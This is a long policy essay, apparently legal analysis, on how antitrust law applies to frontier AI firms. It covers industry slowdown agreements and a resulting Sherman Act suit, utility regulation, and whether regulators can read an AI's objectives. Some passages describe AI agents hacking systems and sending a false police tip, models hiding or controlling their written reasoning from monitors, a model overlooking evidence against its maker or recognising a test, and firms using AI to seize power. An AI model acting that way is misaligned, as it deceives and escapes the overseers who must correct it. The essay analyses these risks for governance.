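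Hitler met leading industrialists three weeks after he took office, and they promised three million Reichsmarks. A week later, the chemical monopoly I.G. Farben paid 400,000. Crane thinks the bargain behind these payments mattered more than the money. A few dominant firms could offer the regime organised support, and the regime could credibly promise them lasting profits from rearmament. Hundreds of competing firms would have had less to offer, and the regime could not have promised them all a monopoly. Farben also had 120,000 employees and several newspapers through which to spread propaganda. Germany had about 2,100 cartels by 1930. They gave the government a ready-made system for controlling production, and a decree of July 1933 let it force firms to join them.

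As the state became a dictatorship, some of the firms also concentrated power in one leader. In 1937 and 1938, Farben absorbed 46 subsidiaries, gave most of its central committee's powers to the company's president and stopped showing financial reports to board members. It would be a similar warning sign if an AI company removed its internal checks while taking on state work.

Stapp (2019), in *Tim Wu's Bad History*, stresses that the donations came late and quotes a historian who considered them closer to "political extortion" than to enthusiastic support. Stapp also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who notes that dictatorships arose in Russia, China and Cuba too and doubts that industrial concentration explains much across all of them. This is a fair objection to drawing a general law from one country. Crane concedes that the Nazis might have been able to organise the whole economy into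 cartels from scratch.

Stapp also warns that a would-be dictator could misuse antitrust powers. Nixon's threat against the television networks had already shown this danger. As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump said his administration would not approve AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned the news channel CNN. In 2017 his Justice Department sued to block the deal, but the courts rejected the case.

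In *Fascism and Monopoly*, Crane (2020) also doubts that democracy requires much stronger antitrust enforcement, since most of the conduct that concentrated the German economy would be illegal today. Crane reached a similar conclusion about Farben, which was formed by a merger in 1925, in an earlier study of the company, *Antitrust and Democracy*. This is less reassuring about AI, because present law could stop Firm B from buying its way to such a position, but not Firm A and Firm C, which get there through their own research. If Crane is right that concentrated economic power helps people seize political power, the danger would be similar however the firm grew.

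### Who commands the firm

The best argument against relying on antitrust law is that it does not govern who controls a company or what they do with it. If two firms had equally capable models and the same sales and contracts, antitrust law would treat them the same, even if one had an independent board and trained its model to obey the law while the other had secretly trained its model to obey the chief executive. Section 8 of the Clayton Act does generally forbid one person to be a director or officer of two competitors, but that rule protects competition between the firms and does not limit a chief executive's power within either.

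Competition does not necessarily make companies politically weak. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four competing AI giants each still make a profit of $100 billion a year, part of which they could spend on politics. The companies could also lobby together, because *Noerr-Pennington* immunity covers joint campaigns.

Dispersing AI is also different from dispersing steel mills. When a court splits a steel company in two, each half gets some of the mills. If it splits an AI company, both halves may get a complete copy of the model. Suppose each firm that has a dangerous model has a 2% chance of trying to seize power with it. With one such firm, the chance of an attempt is 2%. With five acting independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

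1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

Spreading the model to five firms then reduces the overall danger only if the other four, or the government with their help, would stop more than about 80% of the attempts. Rivals with equally good AI might well stop an attempt to take over computer networks, but they would be less useful against a weapon that does its damage before anyone can respond. The numbers are invented to illustrate that the case for spreading the model depends on how well the firms could defend against each other.

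Other laws are better suited to this kind of power because they apply without proof of a market or a monopoly. Procurement rules let a government insist on a second supplier, inspect a model before relying on it and require that it obey the official chain of command, but only for systems the government buys. Export controls can keep weapons technology, advanced chips and possibly trained models from going abroad, but they do little about a firm that uses its model at home. Emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act let the President demand information from companies and put government orders first, which would help against a firm that refused to supply the state but would also strengthen a President who wanted to misuse AI. Criminal law already forbids hacking, biological weapons and conspiracies to overthrow the government by force, and prosecutors can charge an attempt before it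 succeeds, though they would still have to find out what Firm C was building.

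## Why the law bears harder on rivals who agree than on a leader who wins alone

On September 12, 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly said that the industry should slow down. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies under Section 1 of the Sherman Act for agreeing to do so. If one company had instead announced that it was speeding up to leave the others behind, nobody would have had grounds for an antitrust suit.

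### Agreements and single firms

Section 2 requires monopoly power and exclusionary conduct, so a firm that wins alone with a better product does not violate it. Section 1 requires an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade, but not a monopoly. In 1984 the Supreme Court explained the difference on the grounds that a single firm's aggressive competition is hard to tell from exclusion, while an agreement between rivals combines decisions that they should make independently.

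The same ruling held that a parent company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. If Anthropic and OpenAI were one company, its board could order both research teams to stop for six months without violating Section 1. As separate companies they would be taking a serious legal risk, although the effect on customers would be the same. (The merger itself would have to survive Section 7 of the Clayton Act.)

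Courts accept no justification for the few kinds of agreement that are illegal *per se*. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants may then show that it benefits competition, and the plaintiff may reply that the defendants could have achieved that benefit with less harm.

The Supreme Court said in a 1984 case about college football that agreements to limit output ordinarily fall under the *per se* rule. It made an exception because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the colleges' limits on televised games.

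An agreement to slow research closely resembles an agreement to limit output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission used Article 101, Europe's counterpart to Section 1, to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases indicate that rivals may not agree to hold back a technology. But AI companies would be delaying something they consider dangerous, unlike the carmakers, who delayed technology that made their products less harmful.

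### The safety defence in *Professional Engineers*

The main obstacle to arguing that danger justifies a slowdown is a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Court's response, which called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, and a court could not make an exception because competition might be dangerous in one industry.

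The decision does not prevent competitors from writing safety standards, which industries often do. AI companies could argue that a shared test for dangerous abilities makes their models more trustworthy, and so more people buy them. This counts as a benefit to competition. A limit on the pace of research is harder to defend this way, because its whole purpose is to reduce competition between the companies.

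Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests that courts might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. This is a good reason for a legislature to act, but it may not help in court. Under *Professional Engineers*, courts consider only the effect on competition, and protecting bystanders is a different kind of benefit.

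### Four ways to arrange a pause

The companies' antitrust risk depends on how they arrange the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

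| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to test, notify and pause | High, with a danger of *per se* illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells them all when to pause | In between |
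| Legal requirement | Obeying a law | None |

The legally safest private version is also the least likely to work, because a company will hesitate to stop unless it knows that its rivals have stopped too. That takes commitments, inspections and penalties, which Felstead points out would prove to a court that an agreement existed.

Many other kinds of cooperation carry much less risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Companies can probably share accident reports and testing methods too, if they don't discuss prices or release dates.

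The law is also easier on rivals who cooperate to go faster. Under a 1984 statute, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. A venture that notifies the government within 90 days of signing its agreement risks having to pay only actual damages, not triple damages. Firm A's rivals could therefore pool some of their research to catch up, but an agreement among the same companies to slow down could be illegal *per se*.

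### The call to slow down and the lawsuit

Anthropic had said earlier in 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei also wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

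Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported the essay that day. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, the company's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on September 18. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, but they object to a private agreement.

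The subscribers, as plaintiffs, first have to prove that there was an agreement. In a 1939 Supreme Court case, a cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded the same terms from each. The distributors complied. The Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to each other, because each knew that the others had received the same invitation. The subscribers can present Amodei's essay as a similar invitation.

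But the distributors changed their contracts, while the executives mostly endorsed an idea. In 2007 the Court held that a complaint must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Saying "I agree" about the pace of AI does not commit a company to any particular speed. The working meetings might be better evidence, depending on what the companies discussed there.

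The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This seems unfair to Amodei, since a careful company would ask for permission before acting. The argument is stronger against companies that went ahead without waiting for an answer.

Proving a loss will be difficult too. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same price for a model that is worse than competition would have produced. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 10% less to them. They lose

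20 million × $2 × 12 = $480 million

a year, which the court would triple to $1.44 billion. But someone has to establish the 10%, and the FTC's case against Meta showed how hard it is to prove that an improving product would otherwise have improved faster. The plaintiffs themselves concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued.

The companies' answers were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on December 23, 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions yet.

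*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them. Section 1 does not apply to steps a company decides on independently. The plaintiffs may still argue that such steps carry out the September agreement, so even a lawful pause by one company is riskier once executives have discussed it in public.

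### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. By "moat-digging," the administration means that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors.

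FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, had expressed a similar view on September 15. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation, because the rules could keep newcomers out. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

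Some members of Congress had been more sympathetic to a limited exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from July that would protect companies when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

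Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a middle position. They opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all. A third wanted advance regulation of AI instead, arguing that developers' own incentives do not protect the public. The Chamber did not name its experts or say how many held each view, so the report is more a collection of informed opinions than a poll.

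Guidance seems like the right tool for joint testing and sharing information about threats, which are probably lawful already. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and it answers in a *business review letter*. But neither a letter nor a waiver from the agencies would stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, so neither would have prevented the subscribers' suit. Companies that want to agree on their pace therefore need a statute to protect them.

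Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified thresholds. A statute is better than an exemption because elected officials would set the conditions, and companies could not use them as cover for fixing prices. It might still favour incumbents, who can best afford to comply, but companies would at least have to argue for it in public.

### What a joint slowdown would do to a lead

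Suppose again that a firm six months ahead automates its research, which could raise the ratio of its time horizon to the follower's from 3.2 to 64. If both firms agreed to hold to one doubling every 3.6 months, the ratio would stay at 3.2. A joint slowdown could therefore prevent even a decisive lead that would have been won lawfully, which Section 2 cannot do.

But a limit on speed also keeps the firms in the same order. If the agreement halved both firms' speed, to one doubling every 7.2 months, the ratio would stay at 3.2, but the follower would need 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's present level. This is what critics mean by a cartel that protects incumbents.

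A ceiling on capability, by contrast, lets the follower's model catch up with the leader's. If nobody may train a model beyond a certain level until better precautions exist, the leader stops at that level first and the follower reaches it some months later. The leader may still have better unpublished methods or more chips, so it could pull ahead again when the ceiling rises.

Companies outside the agreement would gain ground either way. An outsider six months behind that kept doubling every 3.6 months, while the leaders doubled every 7.2, would catch up in

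(6 / 3.6) / (1 / 3.6 − 1 / 7.2) = 12 months.

Catching up might take longer in practice, since followers learn from the leaders' models. Still, the charge that a slowdown alone would protect incumbents is weaker because companies that hold back their products usually let competitors in. Ferguson's suspicion is more convincing because it concerns a slowdown combined with rules that keep newcomers out. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could also leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up."

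### Parity and caution

Cotra argues that keeping several companies level leaves less slack for safety work. Suppose, for example, that two equally capable labs would each earn $50 billion. If only one pauses for safety work, $30 billion of its business goes to the other. Each lab that skips the pause also adds $10 billion to the expected cost of accidents for both.

| | Other lab pauses | Other lab races |
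|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| This lab races | $70 billion | $30 billion |

Racing earns this lab $20 billion more than pausing, whatever the other lab does. Both labs therefore race and earn $30 billion each, although they would have earned $50 billion each if both had paused. A lab with a six-month lead, by contrast, can pause for three months and still be ahead, though it may choose not to and antitrust law doesn't require it to.

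An enforceable agreement would let both labs be careful without either falling behind, but it is also the kind of agreement Section 1 is most likely to prohibit. The law therefore permits a safety pause most readily when a dominant firm pauses alone. Keeping AI companies equally strong without giving them a way to slow down together could make domination by one firm less likely but an accident more likely.

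Legalizing such agreements would not be enough, because the firm that expects to win has the least reason to sign, and Firm C could sign and then secretly keep training. Companies are more likely to accept a binding limit while several of them still think they might lose the race, as seems to be the case in late 2026. Once one firm is clearly ahead, only a legal requirement could hold it to the same pace as its rivals.

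## Whether antitrust law would still work against very capable AI

In antitrust cases from Standard Oil to Google, people set the prices, signed the contracts and wrote the letters or emails that a court later read. A company with very capable AI could hand much of that work to the AI. Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, predicts that antitrust law as we know it will then collapse within years or decades, because AI will undermine four assumptions behind it:

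- Competitive markets are the best way to find out what people want and who can supply it most efficiently.
- Competition gives firms the right incentives.
- Monopoly is avoidable.
- Enforcers can detect and stop anticompetitive conduct.

If AI could do what competition does, but better, antitrust law would be less necessary. If monopoly became unavoidable or misconduct undetectable, the law would fail even if everyone still wanted it. Crane's "coming wave" also includes robotics, synthetic biology and other technologies, but most of his argument is about AI. He admits his predictions are bold and perhaps speculative.

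### What competition reveals

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because no single mind knows what everyone wants. Prices get around this problem because people show how much they value things by what they pay. Competition also reveals which producers are efficient, because inefficient ones lose money and leave the market.

Crane expects AI to learn these things directly. Amazon has patented a method for shipping goods before customers order them. Disney filmed audiences in a 400-seat test theatre with infrared cameras and used a neural network to judge from their faces how well new material would do. AI can also compare workers and suppliers without waiting for the slow ones to lose out in the market. Eventually companies may shape what people want so thoroughly that there is little left to discover. Crane points out that AI only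 has to do this better than prices do, not perfectly.

This argument may be right about groceries and films, but it is less convincing for AI research. Goldstein and Salib note that even leading experts disagree deeply about how to build better AI. They think the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. A company can know what customers want without knowing which training method will work. Competition may therefore stay informative for longer in the AI industry than in the industries that AI transforms.

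### Incentives

A company that knows exactly what its customers want may still overcharge them. Antitrust law relies on competition to prevent this, and courts judge firms mainly by their conduct because managers' motives are hard to know. Crane thinks an AI's goals are easier to know, because people can read its *objective function*, the mathematical statement of what it is supposed to maximize, even though nobody can follow all the steps by which it reaches a decision. On this view, a regulator could check directly whether a company had told its AI to serve the public, and competition would become "superfluous".

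One of Crane's own examples suggests that this is too simple. A pricing algorithm that learns only from the prices it has tried tends to end up charging monopoly prices, while one that also calculates what other prices would have earned tends to end up charging competitive prices. Both can have the same objective, profit, and differ only in how they learn, so a regulator who read only the objective could not tell them apart.

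### Scale and scope

Crane argues that monopoly will become unavoidable, partly because of the familiar feedback loop in users' data. He also argues that AI could let one firm work across many industries. Designing a car and designing a shoe are very different jobs for people, but an AI may find similar patterns in both. An AI built to write insurance might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses, cars and aeroplanes. He expects a few "megafirms" to absorb much of the economy this way, though they may not be today's largest technology companies.

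Crane takes seriously the objection that people have made this argument before. When Congress passed the Sherman Act, many economists thought that industries with large fixed costs must end in monopoly or collusion. The courts rejected the argument, and competition survived. Crane replies that the advantages of size used to run out fairly early as firms grew, so the government could break up Standard Oil and AT&T at little cost, but that voters would not accept breaking up an AI company if it meant giving up lifesaving medicines. He compares ordering a company to stay small to telling an elephant to stop growing.

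Crane's prediction about scope has held up better than his prediction about scale. One model can now do many kinds of work, but several companies have such models, and competitors have been catching up to the leader within months. The growing use of reinforcement learning has also weakened the feedback loop. A better reason to expect one dominant firm is that AI might speed up its own development, in which case the leader would pull ahead even without more customers.

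Crane also raises the question of how long a megafirm would last. The physicist Geoffrey West found that publicly traded companies have a half-life of about ten years, counting both bankruptcies and takeovers. At that rate, the share still independent after 50 years would be

(1/2)^5 ≈ 3%.

West argues that companies die because they tend to specialise as they age, which a firm with a general-purpose AI might avoid. But even a firm with an ordinary lifespan of ten years would have ample time to use a decisive lead.

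### Conduct that nobody decided on

Scholars estimate that authorities catch fewer than 20% of cartels. AI may make them even harder to catch, because experiments have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and firms using such algorithms may not have made one. The law professor Jonathan Baker has proposed that courts presume an agreement in some markets where rivals set prices by algorithm, unless the firms can show that their prices respond to costs and demand as competitive prices would. Crane thinks this proposal would soon be out of date, because companies would tell an AI to maximize profit without specifying how.

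Collusion is mainly a danger when several AI companies remain. Crane's example of an ice cream machine on a beach is more relevant to a single leader. The machine's owner tells it to maximize profit but never to sell below the cost of an extra ice cream. Suppose that cost is $1, the usual price is $4, and a human seller needs at least $2. The machine learns to drop its price to $1.10 whenever another seller appears, and the other sellers stop coming. A court would find no predatory pricing, because the machine never sold below cost. Its owner may not know why the other sellers stayed away. To prevent this, the law would have to make firms keep their prices up when a competitor arrives. AI companies could cut prices deeply without selling below the cost of serving an extra customer, since most of their costs are fixed.

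Crane says the same difficulties will affect other methods of exclusion, but this seems doubtful for contracts. Firm B's exclusive deals with chipmakers and phone makers need the other side's signature, and a judge can read the terms whether a lawyer or an AI drafted them. The *Microsoft* test also depends on the effect of the conduct, so a plaintiff would not have to find out what the AI was trying to do. Attempted monopolization would be harder to prove because it requires specific intent, and Firm B could say that its AI devised the strategy and that no person meant to gain a monopoly. A court might still infer intent if executives saw what the strategy was doing and kept using it.

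### Crane's three responses

The simplest response is to keep enforcing antitrust law. Crane expects this to continue in some form for a generation or more, partly because businesses adopt new technology slowly. Electricity, for example, took about 40 years to spread widely. He thinks merger control will last longest, since companies have to notify the government before they combine. But merger control would not stop a firm that can grow without limit and so has no need to buy other companies. Crane's estimate may also be too long where one firm has a decisive lead, because its AI could become extremely powerful long before most businesses had reorganised around it.

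Another response is to make the parts of a monopoly compete with each other. A regulator could require a separate AI for each unit and tell each AI to act as if its unit were the whole business. Courts would have to stop treating a parent company and its subsidiaries as a single firm. Crane doubts this would achieve much, because the AIs might learn to collude and the power would stay inside one company.

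Prices could even rise if one unit sold to another. Suppose customers would buy a quantity of 100 − P of a service at a price of P dollars, and the service costs nothing to supply. A single monopolist would charge $50. If one unit supplies the model and another sells the finished service, and each maximizes its own profit, the supplier charges the seller $50 and the seller charges customers $75. Economists call this *double marginalization*, because customers pay two monopoly mark-ups.

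Crane therefore expects governments to give up on competition in these markets and regulate what the AI is told to do. A regulator might order a company's AI to maximize the total benefit to everyone affected and divide it among the firm, its customers and its workers by a set formula. His main reason is that if a few firms run most of the economy, somebody has to decide what their AI should aim for, and voters are unlikely to leave that to the managers. He adds that a share of the benefits would reward a company for improving its product, and that the AI would handle the difficult task of applying the formula.

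Relying on the firm's own AI to estimate how much customers benefit also has a weakness, because a higher estimate lets the firm keep more. Suppose the firm may keep half of the benefit it creates, and its AI estimates that each customer gains $10. If the estimate rises to $14, the firm's share rises from $5 to $7 per customer, whether or not customers are any better off. The regulator would need its own way to measure the benefit.

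Still, unlike antitrust law, the proposal deals with what a company's AI is for, so a regulator could forbid Firm A from training its model to obey the chief executive ahead of the law. The proposal might not reach Firm C, because Crane suggests advance approval for a *dominant* firm's new systems, and Firm C may not dominate any market. To cover Firm C, a legislature would have to make the approval requirement depend on capability.

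### Whether anyone can read an AI's objectives

All of this assumes that a regulator can find out what an AI is trying to do. Companies train a frontier model on enormous amounts of text and then reinforce the behaviour they want, rather than specifying its goals directly. A regulator can read the instructions and the scoring rules, but these do not show what the model has learned to pursue.

AI companies themselves have trouble reading their systems' objectives. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) lists some of the year's failures. OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into computer systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real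 police department. If reading an AI's objectives were easy, the companies would presumably have seen such behaviour coming.

Crane concedes in a footnote that knowing an AI's objective does not make its outputs easy to predict. This concession matters more than he acknowledges, because regulators care about the outputs. Approving the goal of maximizing everyone's benefit would be of little use if nobody could predict how the system would pursue it.

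He was also too pessimistic about the steps in between, at least for a while. Many models now reason in writing before they answer, which gives people a partial but worsening view of how they reach a decision. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able, when asked, to control what their reasoning shows. In the technical report behind those findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they expected.

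OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same view. It finds that models with better initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that later training can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

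*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor. But a regulator would struggle to tell whether a model had become safer or only better at looking safe.

The problem would affect every stage of the supervision Crane has in mind. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after something goes wrong, and they warn that all three may become harder. A regulator could still demand training records, find out who can change a model's instructions and test how it behaves. These checks would be useful, as bank inspections are, but they would tell the regulator much less than reading the AI's intentions would.

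### Enforcers with AI of their own

Antitrust agencies can use AI too. Crane cites a survey of 26 agencies that were adopting computational tools, and researchers have trained software to spot suspicious bids. But Crane thinks firms have the advantage in an arms race with enforcers.

AI would probably help enforcers first by speeding up cases. If it had halved the 35 months between complaint and trial in the Google Search case, the ruling on liability would have come after about 28 months instead of 46. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would still double about eight times in those 28 months. But the defendant could also use AI to produce more expert reports, objections and documents for the other side to read. The judge would still need time to decide, and the losing side could still appeal.

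Investigating a firm is harder if it owns the best AI tools. An agency could rent Firm A's model like any other customer, but Firm A might learn from the agency's questions what the investigators were looking for. The model might also overlook evidence against its maker. The agency could test for this by hiding 100 incriminating documents among the files. If Firm A's model found 60 of them and a weaker rival's model found 90, the agency would have reason to distrust Firm A's model, although a clever model might recognise the test. Using one AI to monitor another is already common, but UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

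An agency could avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own computers. A model some months behind the best would be good enough for some jobs, such as finding an exclusivity clause in a contract. It might not be good enough to work out whether a far more capable system has secretly sabotaged a rival, especially if automated research has widened the leader's advantage.

With Firm C, the agency could not rent the best model at all. Congress could require the company to let investigators use it on secure government computers, but this would put a very powerful system in the hands of an agency that the President controls, which would create a different danger. Agencies can also compel people to testify, an advantage that does not depend on AI. Testimony from an employee who knows what Firm C is doing may help them more than a better model would.

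### Regulating AI as a public utility

Regulation is a more familiar substitute for competition. Governments let railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers keep local or national monopolies, but required them to serve everyone, treat customers alike and charge reasonable prices. Narechania and Sitaraman want to adapt this body of law to AI, along with *public options* (services the government provides itself) and separation between business lines.

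They prefer it to antitrust law partly because judges rarely have technical expertise and their precedents are slow to change, while an agency can consult widely and revise its rules. Private antitrust suits are also a weak substitute for public enforcement in this industry, because a company may not want to sue the supplier of its chips or computing power.

They also don't think open models make such rules unnecessary, because a company that owns cloud infrastructure can take over what others release for free. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database, and competed with its developers.

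The utility duties would fit some parts of the AI industry much better than others:

| Duty | Where it could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Serve every customer | Labs that need chips or cloud servers from a competitor | Firm C does not offer its best model to anyone |
| Treat customers alike | Businesses that build on a rival's model | Small differences in speed or quality are hard to detect |
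| Separate business lines | Cloud companies that also develop AI | One model may serve every line of business |
| Charge a regulated price | Buyers with no alternative to Firm A | Shared costs and weaker incentives |

Price control would be the hardest to apply. Crane is sceptical of it because an AI company's products share so many costs. Suppose Firm A spends $10 billion on training and $100 a year on serving each of 200 million subscribers. If subscribers bear the whole training cost, the break-even price is $150. If Firm A's own drug-design business uses the model enough to bear half of that cost, the break-even price is $125. With hundreds of products, the firm and its regulator could argue for years about how to divide the training cost.

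The usual formula, which allows utilities a fixed return on what they invest, could even enlarge the lead. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that it encourages utilities to invest too much. If the allowed return is 10%, another $50 billion of data centres would entitle Firm A to $5 billion more profit a year. The regulator would then be allowing Firm A to charge customers for computing power that its rivals could not match.

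Goldstein and Salib object that control of price and quality would be "a disaster for AI". The government would have to choose quality standards for an approved monopolist, or ask companies to bid for the right to build what it specified. Either way, officials would decide which improvements to pursue when even experts cannot predict what will work. Goldstein and Salib also see a contradiction in proposing utility regulation alongside measures to create more competitors, because such regulation means accepting a monopoly and trying to manage it.

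Their objection is strong while several companies are racing to improve their models. It is weaker once one firm has a decisive lead, because there are fewer companies whose investments could succeed. If the lead itself is the danger, slowing the leading firm somewhat may be worthwhile. But a low regulated price would also draw customers away from its rivals, so price control is a poor way to slow the leader.

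The objection hardly applies to equal-treatment rules, because they leave companies free to decide what to build. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that such rules can encourage innovation, and that internet applications flourished partly because regulation stopped the companies that carried the traffic from favouring their own services. Goldstein and Salib limit their analysis to AI models, while Narechania and Sitaraman are most worried about the chips and cloud services that models run on. Both could be right, since equal-access rules for computing power would help the competition among models that Goldstein and Salib want to protect.

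They also disagree about public options. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government lab could compete for researchers when Meta has reportedly offered pay packages of $100 million, and they think public money would mostly replace private investment. They would support a state lab that pursued a goal the market neglects. One such goal might be to give antitrust agencies AI that does not depend on the firms they investigate. The lab would not have to build the most capable AI, because following the leader is much cheaper, and adapting an existing open-weight model would cost even less.

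Utility regulation would still leave a powerful company in place, and that company would owe its duties mainly to customers. AT&T was a regulated monopoly when it helped write the Defense Department's study opposing its breakup. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that waiting gives AI companies time to gain this kind of influence, while Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about market power for now. A legislature could act on both concerns by creating a technically competent regulator while the race is still close. The regulator would have the right to inspect unreleased models, but would get the power to set prices only after competition had failed.
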